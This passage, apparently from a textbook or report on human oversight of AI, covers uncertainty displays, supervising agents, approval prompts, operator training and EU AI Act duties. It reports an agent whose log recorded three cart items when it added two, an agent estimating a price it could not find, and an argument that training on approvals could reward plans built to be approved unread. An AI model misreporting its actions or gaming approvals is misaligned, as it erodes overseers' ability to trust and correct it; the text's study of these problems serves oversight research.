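The formats in the last section each describe one event or quantity. A written answer usually contains several claims, and some can be much more certain than others. Suppose a plant operator asks a language model why a pump stopped, and it replies, "The pump tripped at 2:14 because a bearing overheated. The spare is available, and switching to it takes about ten minutes." The operator can't tell from the wording that the time comes from a log, while the cause is an inference, the spare's status comes from a record that may be out of date, and the ten minutes may be a guess.

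A single confidence figure for an answer doesn't show which claim is weak. It can also be ambiguous, because "90 percent confident" could describe the average claim or the whole answer. If an answer makes five claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The designer therefore has to say whether the figure applies to the average claim or the whole answer.

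Readers also draw confidence from how an answer is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that models' confidence in their answers was much better calibrated than the confidence of people who read those answers with a standard explanation. On multiple-choice questions, the readers' errors were mostly overestimates of the models' accuracy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite other studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs that an answer was accurate.

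### Hedging phrases

The simplest way to express doubt in text is a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when it began with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4 percent |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52 percent |
| "I believe it's" | 64 percent |
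| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68 percent |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92 percent |
| "I know it's" | 100 percent |

All the figures are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between 64 and 68 percent means little. The gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is too large to dismiss for that reason. A model that varies its wording for style could therefore change what operators do even when the evidence is the same.

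These percentages don't show which phrase suits which probability. If operators should act on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, then all of them, not just 64 percent, should rely on an answer with a 64 percent chance of being right. A strong hedge can also lead operators to reject answers they should use. If answers that begin "I'm not sure, maybe it's" are right 60 percent of the time, operators who reject nearly all of them will reject more right answers than wrong ones.

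Hedges may also work better in the first person. Villavicencio and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and others, in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. This may be because readers take the first phrase as doubt about the particular answer and the second as a remark about the subject in general.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by having software choose the phrase based on a tested confidence score, instead of letting the model choose the wording. They can then use a few fixed phrases and show next to each one how often such diagnoses are right, as in "The fault is probably in the bearing. About 7 in 10 diagnoses with this score are right."

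### Marking uncertainty inside an answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people use an answer better when they can see where it is uncertain. They gave 192 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all the participants had degrees, and none worked in medicine. For each question, participants read an answer that the language model GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

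The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48, who read the same answers with different displays. The first group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the main claim, with a score for each, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
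|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 percent | 56 percent | 34 percent | 66 percent |
| Whole answer | 66 percent | No clear change | No clear change | 62 percent |
| Each reasoning step | 67 percent | 32 percent | 25 percent | 65 percent |
| Each word | 73 percent | No clear change | No clear change | 65 percent |

Shading the words raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers from 83 to 89 percent and with its wrong answers from 52 to 57 percent. Because half the answers were wrong, the two effects on accuracy cancelled out. If the model were usually right, shading would raise average accuracy, but operators would still miss more of its mistakes.

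Showing participants a score for each reasoning step reduced outside checking but did not increase agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants checked the answer against the diagram instead of other sources. They were also less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.09 for those who saw a single score and 4.25 for those who saw no uncertainty information. None of the displays clearly changed accuracy.

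The level of detail may not have caused these differences, because the displays also used different graphics and different methods of scoring confidence. The shading used the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The other two displays used the model's own statements of confidence, which the researchers adjusted further for the reasoning steps. Better-calibrated scores might have helped more, since the researchers chose methods typical of current systems, which are often overconfident.

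Highlighting uncertain words may not be suitable for the first view an operator sees. A model can give a word a low probability just because several synonyms would fit, and readers may assume that words without highlighting are reliable. Some participants found the highlighting a useful guide, but others called it visual noise.

It seems better to mark whole claims and give the operator evidence from outside the answer to check them against. For the pump, the screen could label the cause as an inference, link it to the bearing's temperature record, and show when someone last updated the spare's status. The operator must also be able to interpret that evidence. One participant in the medical study reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

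### What an agent leaves its supervisor to check

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out over many steps, such as searching websites, running programs and editing files. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, divide overseeing an agent into steering it, monitoring it as it runs and auditing the result afterwards. All three can take a lot of reading. If an agent takes 600 steps and each log entry takes 15 seconds to read, reading the whole log takes two and a half hours.

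Mitchell and colleagues point out that an AI agent's log mixes plans, reasoning, tool settings and results, and often grows faster than anyone can follow. The reader usually started the agent to get something else done, and also has to judge whether each step is safe. A summary saves time but can leave out the one step that went wrong.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how 12 employees of a technology company worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to find out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, the agent added two items to a shopping cart, but its log recorded three.

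A second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of the answer's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 12 with the citations and 15 with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps even when the agent carried one of them out badly.

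The checklist took longest to use, and each summary was tested on different tasks, so it's unclear from this study how much better the checklist is. In a third study, another 12 people used an interface built around the checklist. They found errors faster, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

People can also check a lot without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a defect. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

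In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task the code ignored refunds when calculating a customer's bill. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise the defect.

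A report that all checks passed should therefore also state what the checks covered. For the billing code, the line "Not tested: refunds" would point the reviewer to the defect.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article by Anthropic, which makes this coding agent, reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

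Like a high override rate in a hospital, the 97 percent figure doesn't prove fatigue, since most commands are probably safe. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure for plans doesn't prove that they read plans more closely.

An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of the drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest.

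Anthropic used these results to argue for auto mode, in which a classifier blocks risky commands and lets the rest proceed. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. But the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The article also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which designers need to know to compare it fairly with people. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that frequent prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

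Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is a strong reason not to rely on frequent prompts for safety. Designers can let software handle routine permissions and ask people only about actions with serious consequences. Each request should show what will change and whether the change is reversible. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study also wanted the option to suggest an alternative, rather than only accept or reject.

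### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents damage the human oversight they depend on. Agents produce more than a person can evaluate, so people fall back on quick judgements, such as approving a plan because it sounds sensible. They also get less practice at the work, which makes mistakes harder to recognise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, meaning that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

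Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make later agents harder to supervise. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of good work and train agents on it. If tired users approve fluent plans without reading them closely, this training will reward fluency, and later agents will write plans that are even easier to approve unread. This risk is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened. Their evidence that people lose skills comes partly from self-reports and from studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

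Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers to adopt. Developers should limit what an agent may do without approval, group related changes into one review, and have software do any check that needs no judgement. Before a high-stakes approval, the screen could ask the user what assumption the approval rests on. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the task without AI. They should also stop rewarding volume of output, and should not assign a review to someone who benefits from approving the work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the work gets harder, but they warn that employers could use such data for surveillance.

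The best reply is that people will adapt, partly by approving fewer steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often, perhaps because they had learned when to step in. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people learned to judge search engines by evaluating the results, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

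Dissanayake and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. Participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing hidden defects, but more skilled programmers were. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Skill in the work itself seems to matter more than practice with agents, which supports maintaining that skill. However, the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants as a whole also improved from 28 to 51 percent after they saw how their first three solutions had done, so people may adapt when they find out what they missed, though in ordinary work they may not find out.

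The two sides also partly agree on the remedy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The evidence supports asking reviewers for fewer approvals, giving them better evidence for each one, and telling them later which approvals were mistakes.

### When to check a long task

Checking only at the end lets an early mistake spoil hours of work, but checking every step can take longer than doing the task by hand. Suppose an agent works for six hours, each hour's work has a 90 percent chance of being right, and any mistake spoils everything after it. The chance that the whole task is right is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. If the operator checks only at the end, the agent will repeat an average of 1.8 hours of work. Adding a check after three hours cuts this to 1.1 hours.

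The halfway check therefore saves about 40 minutes, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. Checking every hour would save another 31 minutes but add four checks, so each would have to take less than eight minutes to be worthwhile. This calculation assumes the operator spots every mistake and the agent's second attempt is always right.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuller model of when people should check an agent's work, which includes the time needed to find and correct a mistake. The model puts checks closer together where the agent is less reliable or mistakes take longer to correct. In a test with 48 people supervising simulated agents, tasks took 13.5 percent less time with the model's checkpoints than with one check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred the checkpoints.

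When a mistake can't be undone, a model that minimises time is not enough. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person has no meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or step in after the important change. It recommends setting clear limits on the agent's authority, matching checkpoints to the risk, and giving the person an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action. A person needs to approve a payment before the agent sends it, even if the agent is right 99 percent of the time.

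There is less evidence about tasks that last for hours. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied 17 developers who mostly gave agents small tasks, and call for research on longer ones. The design below applies the findings from shorter tasks to a longer one, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### A reporting design for a six-hour task

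A hospital pharmacy manager asks an agent to compare the stock records of 1,200 medicines with that day's shelf counts, explain any differences, and prepare orders for medicines that are running low. If she had to approve each medicine and spent 20 seconds on it, the approvals alone would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Instead, the designer sets two checkpoints and a short list of reasons to interrupt her:

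| What the agent finds or does | When the manager hears | Evidence that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,110 medicines match their records | Final summary | Figures from the stock database, with a random sample to check |
| 70 differences have a documented cause | Final summary, grouped by cause | The delivery or return record for each |
| Some records don't say whether a "unit" is a box or a vial | First checkpoint | The records, the agent's assumption and its effect on the orders |
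| 20 differences have no explanation | Second checkpoint | The places the agent searched and what it didn't find |
| Orders are ready | Second checkpoint, before the agent sends any | Quantities, prices and the stock figures behind them |
| A controlled painkiller is missing | At once | The last two counts and every withdrawal between them |
| A ward will run out of insulin before the next checkpoint | At once | Current stock, rate of use and when the count was made |

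The first checkpoint comes after 100 medicines, or about half an hour, because a misunderstanding about units would affect everything that follows. If the agent takes "20 units" to mean 20 boxes of ten vials when the shelf holds 20 single vials, it will overstate the stock tenfold and order too little. The agent should collect its questions about units and ask them together.

At the second checkpoint, the manager approves the orders as a group, but she can change or hold any of them. The request gives the total cost and the deadline for cancelling, and marks the orders that depend on an assumption. If she doesn't answer, the agent sends nothing and carries on with work that doesn't need her approval.

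Each claim in the agent's report needs evidence that could prove it wrong. If the agent reports that a medicine's record is 40 boxes too high because staff entered a delivery twice, that claim should link to both delivery entries and the shelf count. A matching grand total is weak evidence because the total stays the same even if the agent credits a return of 30 boxes to the wrong medicine, so the software should compare the medicines one by one. It should take the figures from the database rather than from the agent's account of its work, which could contain the same kind of mistake as the shopping-cart log.

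The summary starts with what the agent left unfinished and what it assumed, then gives the results and a link to the full log. If the manager comes back partway through, the summary also shows what has changed since she last looked. It includes the agent's confidence estimates only if someone has tested those estimates on similar records. Otherwise, it labels each claim as recorded, inferred or not found.

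If the first checkpoint takes ten minutes, the second takes 30 and two interruptions take five each, the manager will spend 50 minutes on the task. Another 20 minutes would let her check 60 of the 1,110 matches at random, which could reveal mistakes that the agent never flagged. If she finds none, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, but that could still mean about 55 wrong records. That may be too many for controlled drugs, so she should check every controlled-drug match herself.

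## Teaching operators to read confidence as a probability

A good display reduces the skill an operator needs, but some of that skill has to come from training. Operators still have to know what a probability means, when the machine is likely to be wrong, and how much one mistake says about it. A designer can turn these aims into questions and ask them before and after a course:

| Skill | Question | A good answer |
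|---|---|---|
| Restate a score as a frequency | The screen gives this patient a 20 percent risk. What does that mean? | Of 100 patients with this score, about 20 develop the complication. |
| Allow for the base rate | The complication is four times rarer here than where the developers tested the model. Can you take a score of 60 percent literally? | No. The real risk is probably well below 60 percent. |
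| Name the conditions where the model fails | When should you check the drone's classification yourself? | When a vehicle has a camouflage pattern that was not in the training data. |
| Judge the system by its record | It gave 70 percent and was wrong. Is it broken? | Calls at 70 percent are wrong 3 times in 10. I'd look at the record before deciding. |

The rows are in a sensible order for teaching, because an operator must be able to restate 70 percent as 7 in 10 before they can judge whether six misses in ten are too many.

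### Counting cases instead of combining percentages

The earlier sepsis example began with 1,000 patients and ended with 16 true alerts out of 114. Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They come from dividing one group of cases step by step, so the base rate is already in the numbers. A trainee who gets the same facts as percentages has to combine them with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability from new evidence.

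A course has to teach people to draw the counts for themselves and to keep working with them, because people who are simply given the counts still get most such problems wrong. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of earlier experiments in 2017 and found that people solved 4 percent of the problems when the facts were given as probabilities and 24 percent when they were given as natural frequencies. Many of those who fail turn the counts back into percentages and then get the formula wrong.

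Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested such a course in 2001, using a computer tutorial that took less than two hours. Some participants learned to lay out the cases as counts, and others learned to put probabilities into Bayes' rule. Both groups could apply their training to new problems, but those who learned to use counts did better immediately afterwards and kept more of the skill over time. The method also carries over to harder problems. Medical students who learned it on a test with two possible results went on to solve 40 percent of problems in which a test had three possible results, and 81 percent of problems with two tests.

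There is good evidence that people can learn the calculation quickly. But that evidence comes from written problems, and it doesn't show that people will use the calculation at work, such as when responding to an alert on a busy ward.

Trainees can practise on real figures. Health Education England, which then oversaw the training of England's health service staff, gives the common blood test for prostate cancer a false positive rate of 75 percent in its guidance on AI, *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*. As with a vendor's false alarm rate, trainees have to work out what the 75 percent is a percentage of. If 75 of every 100 healthy men tested positive, the test would be nearly useless, so the figure must mean that about three-quarters of positive results come from men without cancer.

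### Practice with scored feedback

In this part of the course, the trainee works through past cases with the outcomes hidden, gives a probability for each one, and then sees what happened. She also sees a table like the one designers use to check a machine. If she said 90 percent on 40 cases and was right on 28, the table shows that she was right 70 percent of the time when she said 90 percent. She could not tell from a Brier score alone whether she was too confident or too cautious.

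In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested intensive practice in judging probabilities. Participants in their first experiment completed 11 sessions of 200 judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. At 20 seconds per judgement, one session takes just over an hour, so most courses have time for one. The cases should come from the operator's own work, since the skill may not transfer from quiz questions.

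Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a shorter course, taken by forecasters in tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. The course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with untrained forecasters. But it taught principles of reasoning, such as starting from the base rate, so the gain is not evidence that scored practice in particular helps.

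Both studies taught people to produce probabilities, whereas operators mostly have to interpret the machine's. An exercise closer to their task is to tell trainees that the system marked 20 past outputs at 70 percent, ask how many were right, and then reveal the answer. After a few rounds, they should find that 14 is typical and that 11 or 17 is not unusual. This exercise is extrapolated from the research on forecasters, so designers should check that it improves answers to the questions in the first table.

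### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Many courses only tell operators that the system can make mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared this warning with direct experience of its failures. They had 24 people run a simulated process plant, handling several tasks at once with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the aid missed, while others only heard that failures might occur.

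The people who had experienced misses later watched the plant more closely for faults that raised no alarm. They also made fewer omission errors (failing to act because the machine gave no warning). But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and they made just as many commission errors (following wrong advice).

A companion experiment, also with 24 people, tested how trainees handled wrong advice. Those who had seen the aid fail verified its later recommendations more thoroughly, although the training did not remove the problem completely. The two experiments suggest that people learn to guard against the particular kind of failure they have seen. A course on a sepsis model should therefore include a patient whom the model missed, a false alert, and an alert that gave the wrong reason. Both experiments were small and used simulated plants, so they are better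 evidence for including each kind of failure than for how large the benefit will be.

The designer has to choose these failures deliberately. If a system is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a random sample of 20 has a 67 percent chance of containing no mistakes. But a course with five failures in 20 cases could leave trainees expecting the system to be wrong a quarter of the time. This is a real risk, because Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures of an automated aid affected people more strongly than good experiences. The trainer should tell trainees that the failures were chosen deliberately, give the true error rate, and finish with a larger set of cases in their normal proportions.

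### Lessons on where the model errs

An operator who has seen an AI fail a few times may still not know when to expect the next failure. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes software that uses data to build lessons on this. The software compares people's past decisions with the AI's and looks for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes in plain words what the cases in each group have in common, such as driving on a clear, uncongested highway at night. The software looks for cases that don't fit the description and has the model revise it.

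Each group becomes one lesson. The trainee first does the task on an example from the group, with the AI's answer available, and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the group's description, sees how well people and the AI do on that group, looks through more examples, and gets a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. At the end she repeats every lesson she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on groups of about 50 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, and they could see the AI's answer and its confidence score. They had all first read a card that described the AI and gave its accuracy overall and for several types of image.

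| Training and help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Card only | 77.2 percent |
| Card, then practice with feedback | 80.4 percent |
| Card, then full lessons | 82.6 percent |
| Card, then full lessons, with advice on the screen during the test | 79.9 percent |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points over the card alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. People also decided faster after the lessons, in about six seconds per image instead of eight. However, the 2.2-point difference between the lessons and plain practice could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the descriptions added anything to the practice.

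The lessons had no effect on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. They got about 75 percent right with or without the lessons. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the model's written explanations often already indicated when its answers were uncertain, and that the AI was so much better than unaided people that there was little left to teach. The main results include no later test for either task, so they don't show whether operators would still remember the rules after a month.

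A rule about where a model errs also has to depend on a condition the operator can recognise before knowing the answer. According to the card, the AI was right on 62 percent of photographs with one to four traffic lights and on 90 percent of those with more than five, but someone who can count the lights doesn't need the AI to detect one. Figures for daytime or for streets without cars are more useful because a person can recognise those conditions without knowing whether there is a traffic light. Trainers should drop any rule that fails this test and rewrite the lessons whenever a new version of the model errs in different conditions.

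### Judging a system after a miss

A class can practise judging a system's record on a small example. Suppose a system marks ten calls at 70 percent, and only four turn out to be right. If the system is calibrated and the calls are independent, the chance of exactly *k* right calls is the number of ways to choose *k* calls out of ten, multiplied by 0.7*ᵏ* × 0.3¹⁰⁻*ᵏ*. For four right calls, this is 210 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁶, or 3.7 percent. Adding the chances of three, two, one and none gives 4.7 percent, so a calibrated system would do this badly or worse about one time in twenty.

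A system that gets only four out of ten calls right at 70 percent confidence can still be more likely to be sound than faulty, though some trainees will conclude that there is a 95 percent chance it is faulty. Natural frequencies show why that conclusion is wrong. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 950 are sound and 50 have deteriorated, so that the calls they make with 70 percent confidence are right only half the time. About 35 of the sound systems will get exactly four out of ten such calls right, and so will about ten of the faulty ones. About ten of these 45 systems, or 23 percent, are therefore faulty.

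The result still raises the chance of a fault from 5 percent to 23 percent, which is a good reason to look further. The final figure depends heavily on the starting one. If the supplier has just changed the model, and half of such changes spoil the calibration, the same four right calls raise the chance of a fault from 50 percent to 85 percent.

The class should also ask how the ten calls came to anyone's attention. If 20 hospital wards each review ten calls from a well-calibrated system, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one ward will find four or fewer correct. That ward may complain while the others report nothing.

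Operators should next check whether the calls were independent and whether anything has changed. Six misses on one foggy morning may all have the same cause, and a new sensor or a different group of patients could explain a real decline. Operators should then collect new calls and judge them separately, because the first ten prompted the check. A calibrated system gets 15 or fewer of 30 new calls right about 2 percent of the time, so a result that low would be much stronger evidence of a fault. A better result would not rule out a fault, because a system that is really right half the time would still get more than 15 right in 43 percent of such tests.

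Operators can't always wait for 30 more calls. If a wrong call could kill someone, they should check each output by hand during the review. It also takes fewer wrong calls to raise suspicion when scores are high. If the system is calibrated, ten calls at 99 percent confidence will include two or more wrong ones less than half a percent of the time.

A run of successes deserves the same scrutiny. If a system's 70 percent confidence is accurate, it will get ten calls out of ten right only about 3 percent of the time, so such a run may mean that the system is underconfident. In their War on the Rocks essay, Eichler and Thompson describe hedge funds where a performance coach meets the investment staff during both winning and losing streaks to look for biases. Reviewing an AI system on fixed dates would similarly keep operators from checking its record only after something had gone wrong.

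### Untested proposals for soldiers and clinicians

Eichler and Thompson want the US Department of Defense to teach soldiers basic inferential statistics and the psychology of bias. They say soldiers may get a highly technical manual for new software but little explanation of how it works. A pilot with a hard question about an aircraft can ask an experienced mechanic, but the unit has no such expert for software because contractors build and maintain most of it.

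They propose filling this gap with "application translators", officers or non-commissioned officers who know computer science and statistics. A translator would fix problems, teach the unit about its applications and about probability, and report operators' experience to the developers. If the soldier with the drone noticed that local fighters dress in a way the software ignores, the translator could explain how that affects the score and ask for a correction.

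Eichler and Thompson report no test of either proposal. The experiments on natural frequencies give some support to the statistics classes, provided the classes teach counting more than formulas. Translators are harder to assess. Operators need a record of scores and outcomes to judge a system fairly, and translators could keep that record for the unit, since soldiers on patrol have no time to do it. But qualified translators are scarce, and one who defends the software whenever it fails could increase over-reliance.

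Health Education England's guidance, *Key concept*, has similar aims. It uses the word "confidence" rather than "trust" because people tend to think of trust as something they either have or don't have, while confidence can vary from case to case. Clinicians interviewed for the research said that an AI output should count as an uncertain estimate, like an opinion from outside the team.

The guidance also explains why AI is harder to judge than a laboratory test. A test's error rate stays fairly constant across broad groups of patients, but an AI model's accuracy can fall sharply on cases near the limits of what it was built for. The cases it gets wrong may not be the ones that people find difficult. Health Education England therefore advises clinicians to question predictions that conflict with their intuition or other evidence, but also to take them seriously, because the model may have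 found a pattern that people miss.

This advice is sensible, but it does little to help a clinician decide whether to believe the model or their own judgment when the two disagree. The guidance is based on interviews and existing research, and reports no trial of whether clinicians who follow it make better decisions. It would be more useful with local figures. If a hospital recorded 40 disagreements between its doctors and a model, and the model was right in 30 of them, the doctors would know how much weight to give the model in the next disagreement.

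### Duties under the EU AI Act

The law requires organisations in the European Union to provide some training and oversight. The AI Act became law in 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. The Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
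|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate the systems for them | 2 February 2025, with new wording since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

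Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations now have to support the development of that literacy, taking into account what staff already know and where they will use the system. They need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. The new wording is easier to comply with, but it gives employers less reason to test whether their training works.

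Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate human-machine interface tools" (INNOQ's online copy, *Article 14*). A provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much (passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

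The 2026 regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They apply first to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and later to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including many medical devices. For some of these products, the European Commission can limit Article 14 where the product's own law gives at least equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. The Act does not cover systems made only for military use, so it would not apply to the soldier's drone.

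The delay happened partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Employers therefore have little official detail on what adequate oversight training would include. They can start with the questions in the first table and keep the results.

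### When the display is the problem

Some researchers doubt that training can do much about over-reliance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both experts and beginners show the bias, and so do teams. Simple practice also doesn't overcome complacency, a related problem in which people check the machine too little when they are busy with other tasks.

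This seems to conflict with the process-plant experiments, which Manzey also worked on, but training can make an error less common without preventing it entirely. Trainees who had seen the aid fail checked more, but some still checked too little. A course that removes a third of operators' mistakes is worth having, but it doesn't justify accepting a display that causes them.

Training is also a poor remedy for faults that a designer can remove. No course would have let two operators at Milford Haven handle 275 alarms in under 11 minutes. Professional forecasters misread coloured probability maps despite their experience, and students misread the temperature bracket despite a prominent key. Adding "check above 5 percent" to an alert takes one software change, whereas relying on nurses to remember the figure means teaching it to every new nurse and repeating the lesson whenever the threshold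 changes.

The law may encourage employers to rely on training anyway. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could warn users about automation bias in a manual, but a nurse who knows about the bias still could not guard against it if her hospital gave her so many alerts that she had no time to check any of them.

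A designer can find out what needs fixing by testing trained operators in a quiet room and again during a normal shift. If many of them misread the screen in the quiet room, the designer should change the screen. If they read it correctly there but not on the shift, they probably have too many outputs or too much other work. If they read it correctly in both places but stop relying on the system after one miss, more practice with its record is the better remedy.

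## Combining the machine's estimate with the operator's judgement

An operator who reads a score correctly may still have evidence that the score doesn't reflect. Suppose the drone application gives a group a 70 percent probability of being hostile. Through his binoculars, the soldier sees the men stop to greet a farmer, which harmless groups do four times as often as hostile ones. He has to combine what he saw with the score.

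The easiest way to combine the two is to use odds. A probability of 70 percent is odds of 7 to 3. The greeting is four times as likely if the group is harmless, so the operator divides the odds by four. This gives odds of 7 to 12, which is a probability of 7/19, or about 37 percent.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 groups with this score, 700 are hostile and 300 are harmless. If 20 percent of the hostile groups and 80 percent of the harmless ones greet farmers, then 140 of the 380 groups that greet farmers are hostile, or 37 percent. The group is now more likely to be harmless than hostile, but the risk is still high enough for the soldier to take cover.

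### When both have judged the same evidence

This calculation works only if the machine has not already used the operator's evidence. Suppose the soldier notices instead that the men in the drone's picture are wearing work clothes, which are also four times as common in harmless groups. The application analysed the same picture and has already lowered its score from about 90 percent to 70 because of the clothes. If he divides the odds by four again, he counts the clothes twice and gets 37 percent instead of the correct 70.

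Agreement can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of all groups are hostile, and the soldier and the application each look at the same picture and estimate a 70 percent chance that a group is hostile. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, a probability of 84 percent. If both reacted to the same rifle-shaped object, the second estimate adds no information and the probability stays at 70 percent.

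Most real cases fall between these extremes. The correct multiplier is the probability of the operator's evidence when the event is present divided by its probability when the event is absent, among cases with the same score. Designers can estimate it from past cases if operators record what they saw. Designers can also list the machine's inputs beside the score, so operators can tell which of their own observations the machine has not already used.

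### The radiology experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) tested how well experts combine a machine's estimate with their own judgement. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They had the X-ray alone, with an AI model's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The model was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to the history.

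For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most saw each patient only once, but 68 assessed the same patients with and without the AI, which showed how it changed their estimates. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five specialists.

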